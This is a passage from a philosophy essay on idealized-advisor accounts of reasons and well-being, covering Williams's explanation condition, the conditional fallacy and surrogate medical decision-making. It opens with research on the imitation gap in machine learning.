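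The student may also fail to learn something that the teacher never needs to do. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this with a corridor. The student starts in the middle, the goal is at one end or the other, and the student can see only a short distance. It should pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher can see the goal from the start and walks straight to it, so it never demonstrates going somewhere to look. When situations look identical to the student, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time. A student that copies it perfectly will step left or right at random until it gets near one of the ends. If the corridor extends ten squares each way and the student can see one square, walking straight brings an end into view after nine steps,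 while the random walk takes 81 on average.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that, among situations the student can't tell apart, perfect imitation produces the average of the teacher's choices. If Karim+ were the teacher and Karim the student, Karim would learn to take each drug half the time and would never learn to take the test.

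Their experiments include a task with several doors. One door always gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the student must discover by trial and error. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes each round. A student that can't tell which door is good should enter the code. The teacher knows and goes straight to it, so it never uses the code. With four doors, a perfect imitator would pick at random among the three without codes and average about −0.67. In the experiment, imitation alone scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, scored 0, and ordinary combinations of the two did no better than −0.09.

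The method Weihs and colleagues propose scored 1, the highest expected score for a student without the teacher's knowledge. During training, an extra part of the program predicts the teacher's choices using only what the student can observe. The student imitates the teacher where these predictions are accurate and learns mainly from rewards where they aren't.

The door task was designed to show the gap, so the large difference there is not surprising. Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. When the student had to reach a given position in a simulated home, it succeeded 77 per cent of the time with imitation alone, 79 per cent with rewards alone and 88 per cent with the new method. When it had to find a particular kind of object, the rates were 14, 32 and 30 per cent. On that second task, the new method was no more likely to succeed than rewards alone, although it took somewhat more efficient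 routes.

A better test of the explanation changes only how much the teacher can see. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues trained students with various ranges of vision on teachers with various ranges. Students did almost as well as possible when the teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. The largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst students, which Weihs and colleagues attribute to complications in the training. *IGDrivSim* (2024), which introduces a test of the imitation gap for self-driving cars, reports a similar comparison in a maze. A student that couldn't see a distant goal never learned to explore when its teacher could always see the goal, but it quickly learned the best strategy when the teacher had the same limited view. A teacher with the student's view corresponds to an advisor limited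 to Karim's evidence.

If the better-informed teacher is the only one available, the learner has to get the missing information from somewhere else. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a method that starts with an estimate of how much the learner loses by exploring, and relies on it where the demonstrations give no guidance. Karim would need a similar estimate, since he could watch Karim+ choose drugs for years without learning how much he would lose by taking the test. Weihs and colleagues propose a different method, which requires a score for how well each attempt turned out. Karim+ could supply that if we asked him how good each outcome would be for Karim and left the choice of drug to someone who didn't know the diagnosis.

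## Whether advice keeps the link between reasons and motivation

Tying reasons to an idealized self was meant to explain why reasons move people, as well as to get the cases right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Max and Caroline deciding whether to have dinner at the Alcove. Caroline mentions onion rings the size of doughnuts, and Max mentions how hard it is to park at that hour. Each remark moves both of them somewhat, which is a sign, though not a perfect one, that it gives a real reason. It would be odd to call a remark a reason for Max if it could never move him, however long he thought about it.

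### Williams's explanation condition

In passages that Sobel quotes, Williams holds that if someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for him to do it for that reason, which would then explain his action. Sobel calls this the explanation condition. A reason can meet this condition without actually moving anyone. For example, the man with the bottle of petrol has a reason not to drink from it, and he would act on that reason if somebody told him what was inside.

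Williams's main argument against Owen Wingrave's family relies on this condition. He argues that even if family honour gave Owen a reason to enlist, that reason could not by itself explain anything Owen did, including enlisting. If Owen did enlist, the explanation would have to be something that moved him, such as a wish to end the quarrels at home.

Tubert separates the explanation condition from another requirement that she finds in Williams, the subjectivity condition. It says that a person's reasons must depend on her own wants, projects and commitments, as sound deliberation might develop them. Williams uses explanation to argue for subjectivity. Simon Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, sets out the argument roughly as follows. (Teresa Robertson, who criticized Sobel in 2003, is a different philosopher.)

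1. A fact gives someone a reason to act only if she could act for that reason.
2. She could act for that reason only if it could motivate her.
3. It could motivate her only if acting on it would serve some motive she already has.

It follows that a fact gives someone a reason only if acting on it would serve a motive she already has.

Externalists, who reject this conclusion, mostly attack the third step. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay 2009) collects their objections. John McDowell suggests that a person might come to care about something through a kind of conversion, without reasoning her way to it. Others point out that motivation is a causal process, so philosophers can't tell by reflection alone that a belief never produces a new motive by itself. Finlay thinks nearly everyone has misread Williams. On his reading, Williams was analysing the belief that something is a reason,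 which he took to be the belief that it would explain why one acted if one deliberated soundly.

The first step has much wider support, including from many Kantians and Aristotelians who reject Williams's conclusion. A reason is supposed to favour a particular person doing a particular thing, so it seems she must be able to act on it.

Sobel argues that no reading of "could" in Williams's condition gives him an argument for internalism. If the consideration need only move the person in some possible situation, the condition does not even exclude a reason to count blades of grass for someone who has no interest in counting them, because radical brain surgery might give her the interest. If the consideration must be able to move her after she has deliberated soundly from her own motives, the condition rules out appeals to surgery, but it only restates internalism and so can't be an argument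 for it.

### The objection to the advice model

The explanation condition makes trouble for the advice model even if Williams's larger argument fails.

1. A consideration gives A a reason to do something only if it could move A to do it.
2. On the advice model, A has a reason to do whatever A+ would want A to do.
3. A+ may have no motive to do that thing himself.
4. A may have no access to what A+ wants, or to the information behind it.

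So A may have a reason that could move neither A nor A+ to act.

The squash player illustrates the third premise. His calm self wants him to leave the court but has no wish to leave it himself. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Johnson objects that A+ has only an "advising" desire, whose existence "does not imply that anyone at all desires to do those things". Tomas illustrates the fourth premise, since he may walk past the restaurant every day without hearing of the food that Tomas+ wants him to try.

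The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because the explanation condition requires the consideration behind the advice to be able to move A, but does not require A to know about the advice. The furious player may notice that his hands are shaking and leave the court because of that, without working out what a calm version of himself would want. His anger is why his calm self wants him to go.

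### Johnson and Wiland

Johnson's 1997 paper turns the objection into a dilemma. If the advice model connects a person's reasons with advice, it is not a form of internalism. If it connects them with motivation, it becomes the example model.

If we try to restore the missing link by adding that a rational A would follow the advice, the advice model collapses into the example model, because A then has a reason to do something only if he would be moved to do it were he rational. This brings back the wrong answers. The squash player would be calm if he were rational, so he would not be moved to walk away, and the model implies that he has no reason to.

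This overlooks that people can respond to reasons without being ideally rational. A friend could take the player by the arm and tell him he is about to hit somebody, and he might leave for that reason while still in a rage. The reason would then be linked to what could motivate the actual player, even if the calm player would not be motivated to leave.

Wiland (2000), in *Good advice and rational action*, doubts that the advice model collapses and thinks it leads the opposite way, towards some version of externalism. People cannot find out what their fully rational selves would advise, and they take advice only from other people, so a theory based on advice ought to be about other people's advice. Suppose a wise neighbour tells a selfish man to visit his sick mother. She need not be thinking about what he already cares about, and her advice may be good even if the visit would serve nothing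 he wants. A+, by contrast, is a version of the man himself and at least begins from his motives.

However, Wiland concludes only that relying on other people's advice may or may not support internalism. That depends on what good advisers would recommend, which we can't know unless we are fully rational ourselves. His point about access also does not refute Smith's definition, since what A+ would want could determine A's reasons even if nobody ever found it out. It is a problem only for someone who thinks the recommendation itself must motivate A.

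A later paper, *Some Advice for Moral Psychologists* (Wiland 2003), argues that Smith relies on too simple a picture of how advice works. Advisers sometimes recommend one thing to bring about another. In one of Wiland's examples, which Tubert retells, a therapist tells a couple to abstain from sex so that they will have more of it. Tubert answers that the therapist is treating the couple rather than advising them, just as she would be if she worked their limbs with strings, like puppets. Advice in the relevant sense is sincere and appeals to a person's reason. This restriction matters to the explanation condition because people can be manipulated into doing the right thing without doing it for the reason that makes it right.

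Rosati proposes a different place for the link, in a passage about a person's good that Sobel quotes. On her "two-tier" internalism, the fact that A+ would care about something for A settles A's good only if that fact would matter to A when she reflected in the best conditions people can normally attain. A need not care about the thing itself. Railton's dehydrated traveller, for example, may have no desire for clear liquids but still care, when he reflects calmly, that a better-informed version of himself would want him to drink them. This gives him a motive to listen to the advisor, which Johnson thought the advice model could not provide. Sobel thinks Rosati's proposal is better than Williams's suggestion that every rational person wants to be correctly informed, but he suspects that a person's motives should not affect what counts as sound deliberation.

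### Sobel gives up the condition

Sobel agrees that the advice model conflicts with the explanation condition, and concludes that the condition is false. He points to fragile reasons, which A has and A+ lacks. He argues that there may be no single version of a person who both has such a reason and would conclude, after sound deliberation, that he should act on it. These reasons are external by Williams's definition, so Sobel thinks a good theory has to allow external reasons. He adds that Johnson's 1999 paper, which he read too late to discuss, contains compelling arguments for some of the same conclusions.

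This doesn't support Owen's family, because Sobel remains a subjectivist. He thinks a person has the reasons she does because of her own motives. If Owen+ has thought everything through from Owen's motives and still doesn't want Owen to enlist, then on Sobel's view Owen has no reason to enlist. In Tubert's terms, Sobel drops the explanation condition and keeps the subjectivity condition.

Sobel thinks that the subjectivity condition was always the more interesting one. On Groundhog Day, a groundhog's return to its hole is supposed to predict six more weeks of winter, but nobody believes it causes them. An internalist could likewise treat informed motives as reliable signs of reasons that come from somewhere else. Korsgaard, a Kantian, agrees with Williams that reasons must be able to motivate rational people, but they disagree about where reasons come from. Internalism doesn't settle that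 question, so Sobel sees little point in looking for a version of it that survives his objections.

### Whether Sobel's cases refute Williams

Teresa Robertson argues that Sobel's cases have the wrong logical form to refute Williams. As she understands Williams, if a consideration gives someone a reason, then there is some possible situation in which he deliberates soundly and acts because of it. Sobel replies with superfragile reasons, which nobody can have and be moved by at the same time. Robertson argues that both claims can be true, because a consideration might move someone only in situations where he no longer has the reason. She compares this to a table that a carpenter made with one nail but could have made with another, even though the same table couldn't have come from both sets of materials.

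A counterexample would have to be a case in which someone has a reason but is not moved by it after sound deliberation in any possible situation. Ordinary fragile reasons are not counterexamples. The ignorant man with a reason to go to the library, for instance, could realize how little he knows and go there because of that.

Robertson is right about the logic, but the table is not a perfect comparison. If the table was made with the second nail, that doesn't suggest it was also made with the first. But if someone deliberates soundly, with true beliefs, and acts because of some consideration, that consideration presumably gives him a reason. If this is always so, and nobody can have a certain reason while being moved by it, then nobody who deliberates soundly can be moved by it, and Sobel has his counterexample. Williams gives only a necessary condition for having a reason, so he could reject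 the assumption that this is always so, but he would have to explain how a person could think soundly and be moved by something that gives him no reason. The dispute then depends on whether there are any superfragile reasons.

According to Tubert, Sobel answered Robertson by describing such reasons more generally, as ones a person can appreciate only through first-hand experience. Tubert doubts that any such reasons exist, since someone we trust can vouch for an experience in advance, as Tomas's friend could.

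Simon Robertson discusses two candidates that don't rely on special experiences. One is Elijah Millgram's example of Archie, who is so insensitive that he upsets people in their grief. Archie has a reason to stay away from a funeral, but Millgram argues that if he could see this reason, he would be sensitive enough to go. This isn't very convincing, because Archie's sister could persuade him that he always upsets mourners without making him any better at comforting them.

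Mark Schroeder's example is harder to dismiss. Nate loves successful surprise parties thrown for him and can't stand unsuccessful ones. His friends are hiding in his living room, so he seems to have a reason to go in. But he can't act on that reason, because if he knew about the party, it would no longer be a surprise and he would want to stay away. The advice model gives the right answer, because Nate+ knows about the party and wants the unsuspecting Nate to go in. On the example model, Nate has no reason to go in, because nobody can surprise Nate+.

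Simon Robertson defends the explanation condition against both cases and thinks that much depends on how we distinguish one reason from another. This might matter in Nate's case. Suppose his reason to go into the living room is that he will enjoy what happens there. He can act on that reason, because a friend could tell him that he'll be glad if he goes in, and a vague enough hint wouldn't spoil the surprise. But Nate will enjoy himself only because there is a surprise party, and the fact that there is one also seems to count in favour of going in. If that fact is a reason in its own right, the explanation condition is false.

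### Tubert's defence

Tubert thinks the advice model and the explanation condition are compatible. On her formula, A has a reason to do something if and only if A+, deliberating soundly and taking as given A's capacities and unmotivated desires (those that don't rest on other desires), would advise A to do it. She adjusts the explanation condition to match, so that the consideration must be able to move A in some possible situation where A's capacities and unmotivated desires are the same. Brain surgery no longer counts, because it changes them. A woman who wants to reach the beach quickly but doesn't know which bus is fastest still satisfies the condition, because the fact about the bus could move her by way of a desire she already has.

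Tubert's version is a good answer to Johnson, who objected that a person need not want to do what A+ advises. On this version, A already has a desire that the act would serve. Because the motive belongs to the imperfect person, the advice model doesn't turn into the example model.

Tubert also argues, against Pettit and Smith, that the advice model can't yield external reasons. Pettit and Smith suggested that A has a reason to act whenever A+ wants A to act, and that the reason is internal if A has the capacity to recognize this and respond to it, and external if not. Tubert replies that their own squash example rules out external reasons. The calm player doesn't want the furious one to shake hands, because he allows for what the furious one can't do. He must therefore also allow for the considerations the furious one can't respond to. Such an advisor will never recommend an act on grounds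 the person can't respond to, so every reason on the advice model will be internal.

The argument is weak where it moves from the player's incapacity to Nate's. There is no point in wanting the furious player to do something he can't do, but Nate can walk into his living room. He can't make the party his reason for going in, but that gives Nate+ no cause to change his mind. Tubert could reply that advice differs from a mere wish. She quotes Williams's remark that advice offers someone a candidate for the conclusion of his own deliberation, and Nate+ can't offer Nate the party in that way.

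Tubert accepts that, on this reply, a consideration gives a person no reason if he could not recognize and respond to it in his circumstances, though she doubts that there are clear cases in which it would seem to give him one. The man who thinks he is James Bond may be such a case. If he is so deluded that no doctor, friend or relative could ever convince him that he is ill, then on Tubert's account his illness gives him no reason to see a doctor. Many people will find that harder to accept than the idea that he has a reason he can't act on.

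### Who should mind

The example model easily satisfies the explanation condition, because on that model a person's reasons would always move some version of that person. But it misses fragile reasons such as Tomas's and Nate's. The advice model includes these but leaves open whether they could move anyone. Tubert's version keeps the condition but probably loses some of the reasons that made the advice model attractive.

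How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. Someone who wants to use Williams's argument against Owen's family needs the explanation condition, because the argument starts from it. Sobel can no longer use that argument and must defend subjectivism in some other way. The condition also matters for blame. Williams holds that, roughly, we can blame someone for not doing something only if it would have been right to advise him to do it at the time, and he thinks advice is pointless when the person can't take it. On the advice model, Archie had a reason to stay at home even if he couldn't see why he should, but in that case it would be unfair to blame him for going.

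Theories of a person's good need only a weaker link to motivation. Railton thinks a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail in any way to engage him. A good can meet this requirement by engaging a person when he gets it, even if the thought of it could never have led him to seek it. Nate's party does so as soon as he opens the door.

Someone who is only trying to find out what a person wants may not need the explanation condition. Nate's friends had to work out whether he would love to find them in his living room, and it made no difference that he couldn't go into the room for that reason. Their answer did have to depend on what Nate cares about and not on what they thought he ought to enjoy, but the subjectivity condition is enough to ensure that.

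## Accounts that idealize less, or not at all

Nate's friends needed to know only that he loves successful surprise parties; they did not have to imagine a Nate who knew everything. Several philosophers think that a definition of a person's reasons, or of a person's good, can idealize the person almost as little. If the idealization causes the trouble, a smaller one might cause less, and a definition with no idealization might cause none.

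### Correcting only what bears on the choice

Teresa Robertson pointed out that Williams's deliberator need not know everything. She states his condition as a conditional. A person has a reason to do something only if, were she relevantly informed and rational, she could reach the conclusion to do it from the motivations she already has. The man who mistakes petrol for gin only needs to learn what is in the bottle. He can then reason from his wish for a gin and tonic to the conclusion not to drink the petrol, even if he learns nothing else.

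This is enough for many of the cases that refute the example model. The ignorant man, for instance, can reason his way to the library if he knows only that he lacks some information and will suffer for it. Mark van Roojen gave several similar examples in *Motivational Internalism: A Somewhat Less Idealized Account* (2000). Robertson observes that van Roojen's examples count against a theory that requires full information and full rationality but not against a less demanding one.

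Williams's account can also handle the squash player. Smith complained that Williams's conditions don't clearly rule out anger, but in this case that looks like an advantage. A player who has the facts and can still reason might conclude, while enraged, that he had better leave. If his rage also leads him to conclude that he should hit his opponent, Williams doesn't have to grant that he has a reason to hit him, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for having a reason.

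Williams raised the conditional fallacy as an objection to John McDowell's proposal that a person's reasons depend on what would move someone fully virtuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams objected that people have some reasons because they fall short of virtue. A manager who bullies his staff when he is tired has a reason to cancel a late meeting that a virtuous manager would hold. Critics then made the same objection to Williams's own account, since people also have some reasons because they can't deliberate soundly.

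Limiting the idealization to the choice in hand doesn't help with Robertson's case of Emma. Emma has a brain condition that makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill will cure her, but it causes extreme and everlasting pain if taken by anyone who can deliberate soundly about even one question. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take the pill, yet a version of her who could deliberate soundly about the pill, and about nothing else, would refuse it. The case is contrived, but it only exaggerates the familiar fact that a medicine can help someone who is ill and harm someone who is well.

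Robertson calls this an apparent counterexample and leaves open whether it is a real one. Williams may be able to answer it by separating the time when Emma deliberates from the time when she acts. Suppose that Emma had a lucid hour on Monday and knew it would not last. She could soundly conclude that she should take the pill on Tuesday, when she would again be unable to deliberate, and she could leave it by her bed with a note. If she took it on Tuesday because of what she had decided on Monday, she would arguably be acting on a sound conclusion, and for the very consideration that gives her a reason. The real Emma never has lucid hours, but that does not undermine this reply, since Williams asks only what she could conclude if she did deliberate soundly.

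This defence may work, but it does little for the modest account, because it amounts to the advice model. A person who deliberates soundly on Monday wants something for a self who does not, and both selves belong to the same life.

### A conversation in place of a transformation

In *Internalism About Reasons* (2014), Kate Manne leaves the person as she is and imagines her talking to an advisor, another human being who has all the relevant information and can reason as well as any human could. Hyun, who criticizes the view, adds that the advisor is also virtuous, wise, well disposed towards the person and ideally suited to getting through to her. The person has reason to do only what this conversation would leave her motivated to do.

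Because the person doesn't become someone else, she can still have some of her failings after the conversation. The squash player may still be shaking with anger when the advisor finishes, yet see why he should go home.

Manne anticipated the conditional fallacy. Hyun illustrates her reply with Mr. Thirsty, who also believes that his glass of petrol holds gin. He seems to have a reason to find out what is in the glass. But once a fully informed advisor has reasoned with him, he will know what is in it and won't want to find out. Manne answers that we should divide conversations more finely. In one short conversation, the advisor tells him that the glass doesn't hold what he thinks and asks whether he would like to know what it does hold. He would, so she recommends that he find out, and at that moment he wants to. On Hyun's reading, Manne's considered view is that there must be some conversation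 with the advisor, perhaps a short one, that would leave the person motivated.

Hyun accepts this as a plausible answer about Mr. Thirsty but doesn't mention a problem with it. A conversation can stop too soon as well as run on too long, and if it stops before Mr. Thirsty learns that the drink is petrol, he will still want to drink it. Manne's condition is only a necessary one, so it doesn't follow that he has a reason to drink petrol. But the original condition ruled that reason out, and the revised one does not, unless Manne can say how much reasoning a conversation must contain to count.

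The reply doesn't help with lonely Ms. Introvert or hungry Mrs. Prideful. Hyun stipulates that even the shortest conversation exhausts Ms. Introvert and that talking to the advisor immediately depresses Mrs. Prideful, so dividing the conversations more finely wouldn't prevent the harm.

Manne may still have an answer about Mrs. Prideful, who becomes depressed when she realizes that the other person is far more rational than she is. A wise advisor who is good at getting through to people could keep her from realizing this, since persuading a hungry woman to have a snack doesn't require showing much reasoning. Ms. Introvert is a harder case because being talked to changes her, and the definition requires that someone talk to her.

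Hyun also uses Ms. Introvert to reject the premise behind Manne's view, that a reason is a consideration the ideal advisor could aptly cite while reasoning with the person. Ms. Introvert's reason to call her friend is that she is lonely and craves company. The advisor can't cite that, because once they are talking it is no longer true. Manne supports the premise by pointing to the close connection between reasons and the activity of reasoning with someone. Hyun thinks we can instead explain this connection by saying that reasoning with someone means helping her recognize a consideration as a reason. That explanation seems at least as natural, and if it is right, reasons come first and we can't define them in terms of the conversation.

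Manne calls her internalism sad because it implies that a callous husband who beats his wife may have no reason to stop. Hyun argues that her internalism is false, and concludes that we can go on believing the husband has every reason to treat his wife better. But Hyun's counterexamples refute only one way of connecting reasons with motives. Sobel, a subjectivist, would agree that this connection fails, and could still hold that a man has no reason to be kind if kindness would serve none of his motives.

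### Letting the person choose the idealization

Rosati's two-tier internalism keeps a demanding idealization but adds a second requirement that depends on the actual person. A+'s concern for A counts only if that concern would matter to A when she was thinking clearly, which presumably means sober, rested and not in a hurry. Rosati argues that internalists should accept this requirement too, because an improved standpoint that means nothing to a person can't settle what is good for her.

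The petrol drinker passes the test easily, because in a calm moment he would care very much about what he would want if he knew what was in the bottle. The veto is most useful where A+ is a bad advisor. If learning all about snails would make people want to count blades of grass, a sensible person told this would not care, and counting grass would not become good for her. Ruth, contented with her garden and her shop, might likewise dismiss the news that a vastly cleverer Ruth would find her life not worth living. But the news might instead shake her, and the veto would not protect her if she would not use it.

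But the second tier is another conditional, about what A would care about if she were in good conditions for reflecting, and those conditions can change her too. Suppose Vera worries constantly and relies on advice. On her few calm days she trusts her own judgment completely and doesn't care what anyone else would recommend, including a better-informed version of herself. If calm is best for reflecting, nothing that Vera+ wants for Vera counts towards her good, although Vera would welcome the guidance on nearly every day. Being calm removes the concern that the definition requires, just as full information removed Tomas's wish to try the food.

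Rosati could repair this as Smith repaired the example model, by asking whether calm Vera would want anxious Vera to listen. But anxious Vera may then wonder why she should defer to a calm woman so unlike her, and the second tier was supposed to answer that sort of question.

Sobel doubts that motives should shape what counts as sound deliberation, and his doubt has some force here because Rosati's view makes the improved standpoint depend on temperament. If a man thinking as clearly as he ever does gives no weight to what he would want with better information, then on Rosati's view better information has no authority over him, and a theorist has no way to correct his mistakes.

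### The charge against advisors

Some defenders of deliberative accounts, such as Williams's, deny that these accounts commit the conditional fallacy and argue that advisor accounts are prone to a closely related error. They think advisor accounts must still appeal to the person's own motives. In their view, an advisor account can avoid the error only by accepting the idea that motivated deliberative accounts, so it is not much different from them or much better.

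The case of Ruth and the snails shows how such an error can arise. A theorist can avoid it by having the advisor take A's unmotivated desires as given, as Tubert does, but Williams had already started from the person's own motives.

Advisor and deliberative accounts therefore agree on whose motives matter. They differ on whose situation the deliberation concerns, and that difference settles Emma's case. Even if Emma+ deliberated only from Emma's own motives, she would want Emma to take the pill but would refuse it herself. Deliberative accounts can reach the same result only with something like the lucid Monday. So the charge that advisor accounts are no real improvement seems too strong.

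### Whether to idealize at all

If an account already relies this much on A's own motives, it may not need A+. David Enoch pressed this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and Sobel quotes his main example in a reply. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to put a new battery in his watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, he would have no such reason, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Subjectivists hold that a person's wants make things good for her, so Enoch asks why anyone should correct those wants first.

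Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural rationale for using people's actual wants, but a theory that does so gives hopeless answers. A theory that uses idealized wants gives better answers, but the only good rationale for it is that those wants are a better guide to some independent fact about a person's good, and subjectivists deny that there is such a fact. Enoch concedes that a philosopher who proposes to reform how people think about value, rather than describe it, is in a better position to justify idealizing. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis all offered their theories in something like that spirit.

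Sobel answers that the independent fact to detect is what an option would be like, not how good it is, as his ice cream test illustrated. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. She wants the marriage she falsely imagines, so in a sense she doesn't want the one she would actually have. Correcting her picture shows what she wants when she understands what the marriage would be like. Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted accounts based on idealized wants in order to guarantee particular answers, since critics have always complained that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

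Enoch also claimed that subjectivists should start from actual wants, because they hope to show that a person's good is not alien to her. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd for a visitor to refuse because the wants he formed on hearing the answer would not be his own. People also have actual wants that feel alien to them. This seems right, and it removes much of the presumption in favour of actual wants. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* responds to Sobel's reply.

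Sobel's rationale for idealizing doesn't protect the theorist from the conditional fallacy, though. It requires a perfect forecast of what each option would be like, and a perfect forecast is what spoils Tomas's appetite. Sobel's own example is a first kiss. Someone who had experienced every first kiss open to her could no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anybody, so it is hard to see how she could forecast them all accurately.

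The petrol drinker gives a subjectivist no good reason to idealize, because, as Sobel acknowledges, his mistake concerns only the means to something he wants. On Donald Hubin's theory, a person's reasons depend only on her actual intrinsic wants, the ones she has for the sake of nothing further, and on what really serves them. The drinker wants a gin and tonic, or perhaps just a pleasant drink, and petrol is neither. He therefore has no reason to mix it with tonic, and we can conclude this without considering what he would want if he knew it was petrol. The marriage case is less simple. On Hubin's view, the woman's disappointment would be a sign that she never intrinsically wanted this marriage, but it would not make that true.

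Enoch asks why Hubin counts these wants and not the others, and thinks Hubin needs a rationale as much as Sobel does. There is a fairly good rationale for leaving out wants for means. The drinker wants the liquid in the bottle only because he wants gin, so counting both wants would count his want for gin twice and add his mistake about what is in the bottle.

Eden Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarizes a 2019 argument that subjectivists about welfare needn't idealize, meaning they needn't say that what benefits you is the satisfaction of attitudes you would have if you were fully informed or fully rational. Lin rejects subjectivism because nearly all existing versions have implausible implications for newborn infants. The question still matters to those who reject subjectivism, because a list of the things that are good for people would plausibly include something like getting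 what one wants, and its defender would have to say which wants count. Dale Dorsey disagrees with Lin about subjectivism and holds that it does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists have supposed.

Sobel's pineapple example tests the view that no idealization is necessary. Someone has never tried pineapple and has no desire to, but would love the taste. A subjectivist who appeals only to actual wants can say that this person wants to enjoy his food, and that pineapple would serve that want. If he has no such general want, the subjectivist can add that he would like the pineapple while eating it, and that this liking would be an actual attitude too. Subjectivists can therefore keep much of what made idealization attractive while appealing only to actual attitudes.

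A common argument for idealizing is that people sometimes adapt their wants to bad circumstances. A girl whose family would never let her go to school may stop wanting to go, and it seems wrong to say that missing school is then no loss to her. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences, and many would replace them with the wants she would have had under better conditions. Lemaire (2020) argues in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* that these cases count against idealizing, and that a subjectivist who doesn't idealize can still explain why the girl's well-being involves more than fulfilling her adapted wants. For instance, she may still want to read her cousin's letters, or not to depend on her brothers, and school would help with both. It would be much harder for him to explain why missing school is bad for a girl who had lost those wants too.

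### The price of escaping

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, conditional-fallacy objections plausibly succeed against any nontrivial theory that ties a person's reasons to what would motivate her in other circumstances. The cases of Emma and Ms. Introvert support this. If we imagine the person doing one piece of sound reasoning, or talking briefly with an advisor, instead of becoming omniscient, counterexamples become rarer and odder but don't disappear. These modest accounts could still serve as rules of thumb, but as definitions they fail if even one counterexample is possible.

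A theory that uses only a person's current intrinsic wants avoids the conditional fallacy. It still contains a conditional, because an act serves a want only if it would bring about the thing wanted. But the condition is that the person performs the act, and the changes this would cause are just what she needs to know about when she decides. They can't distort the answer as the effects of making her omniscient can.

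Such a theory avoids the problem only if it keeps to present wants, and some cases suggest that future wants matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who will travel to Israel in six months and will then regret knowing no Hebrew, but who doesn't care about this now. He seems to have a reason to start studying. Lin has explored a view on which a person's future wants, as well as his present ones, can give him reasons. This would explain the traveller's reason, since he will wish he knew Hebrew if he doesn't study. But Lin points out that what a person does now can affect what he will want, so such a theory has to say which of his possible future wants count. The man who has never tried pineapple, for example, will want it only if he eats some.

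If every want counts, including those an act itself creates, the earlier problem returns. Taking an addictive drug creates a craving, and the next dose satisfies it, so a person with no interest in the drug would have a reason to start. The want would exist only because he had done the thing it was supposed to justify, much as the sturdy iron pot would break only because of the charge fixed to it. Lin proposes a solution and extends it to a similar problem for theories that use idealized wants.

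Accounts that appeal only to a person's present wants avoid this problem but have others. They imply that he has no reason to try pineapple or music if it would serve nothing he wants now, even if he would love it. They also imply that if he wants to drink a saucer of mud for its own sake, he has some reason to. Internalists who accept the second implication usually add that the reason is too weak to be worth mentioning.

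The theory also doesn't imply that Karim should have his test, because taking drug A would best serve his wish to get well. The theory doesn't idealize his wants, but which drug best serves them still depends on facts he doesn't have.

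## Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Doctors and judges often have to rely on an idealized self when a patient can't make a medical decision. A surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for the patient. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if competent, which roughly means able to understand the information, weigh the options and choose freely. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, distinguishes this standard from two others. Under the best interest standard, the surrogate should do what best protects the patient's interests. Under the precedent autonomy standard, the surrogate should carry out a decision the patient made while still competent.

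Often there is no such decision to carry out, because most people never write an advance directive, a document that sets out the treatment they want if they become unable to choose (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 2025). Phillips and Wendler's *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014) cites a study in which 47 per cent of adults over 65 needed a surrogate within 48 hours of entering hospital.

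English judges developed substituted judgment in the early nineteenth century to decide how to spend an incompetent man's money. Until then, they could spend it only for his own benefit, so they couldn't help his needy relatives, even if he would obviously have wanted to. The new doctrine let them act as he would have acted if competent. Asking what he would have done works well in such cases, because regaining his mind would hardly change whether a rich man wanted his niece to have some of his money. In medicine, though, the incompetence is often part of the illness, and imagining the patient competent can change the decision.

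### Taking the standard literally

Phillips and Wendler report an objection about a woman who has had a stroke. If she were competent, she presumably would not have had the stroke, so she would not want drugs for it. On a literal reading of the standard, her surrogate should therefore refuse them. Similarly, the man who thinks he is James Bond would not need a doctor if he were sane.

No sensible surrogate would refuse the drugs. She would imagine that the patient had still had the stroke but could think clearly about it. But she may also have to consider her own part in the decision. A competent patient might choose to have his ventilator switched off. If he can't choose, his daughter has to, and she may feel for years that she killed him. Knowing this, he might prefer that she leave it on. So what he would choose for himself may differ from what he would want her to choose for him.

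It is also unclear how competent we should imagine the patient to be. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue in *What the Patient Would Have Decided* that the standard offers surrogates little or no guidance until someone settles this. Phillips and Wendler describe a patient who often misjudged probabilities. If we imagine him only as competent as he used to be, he would misjudge the risks of a proposed treatment too, and his surrogate would have to copy the mistake. If we imagine him as perfectly rational, he would not make the mistake, but his surrogate would need to know what a perfectly rational version of him would want.

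Some philosophers have amended the substituted judgment standard by using possible worlds, much as Smith does in the advice model. In *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, Johansson and Broström (2011) accept that this may avoid the objection about flawed counterfactual reasoning, but argue that the amendments so far show too little understanding of the standard's moral basis. Doctors respect competent patients by following the decisions they actually make, but even under the amended standard it isn't obvious that following an imaginary decision respects the patient.

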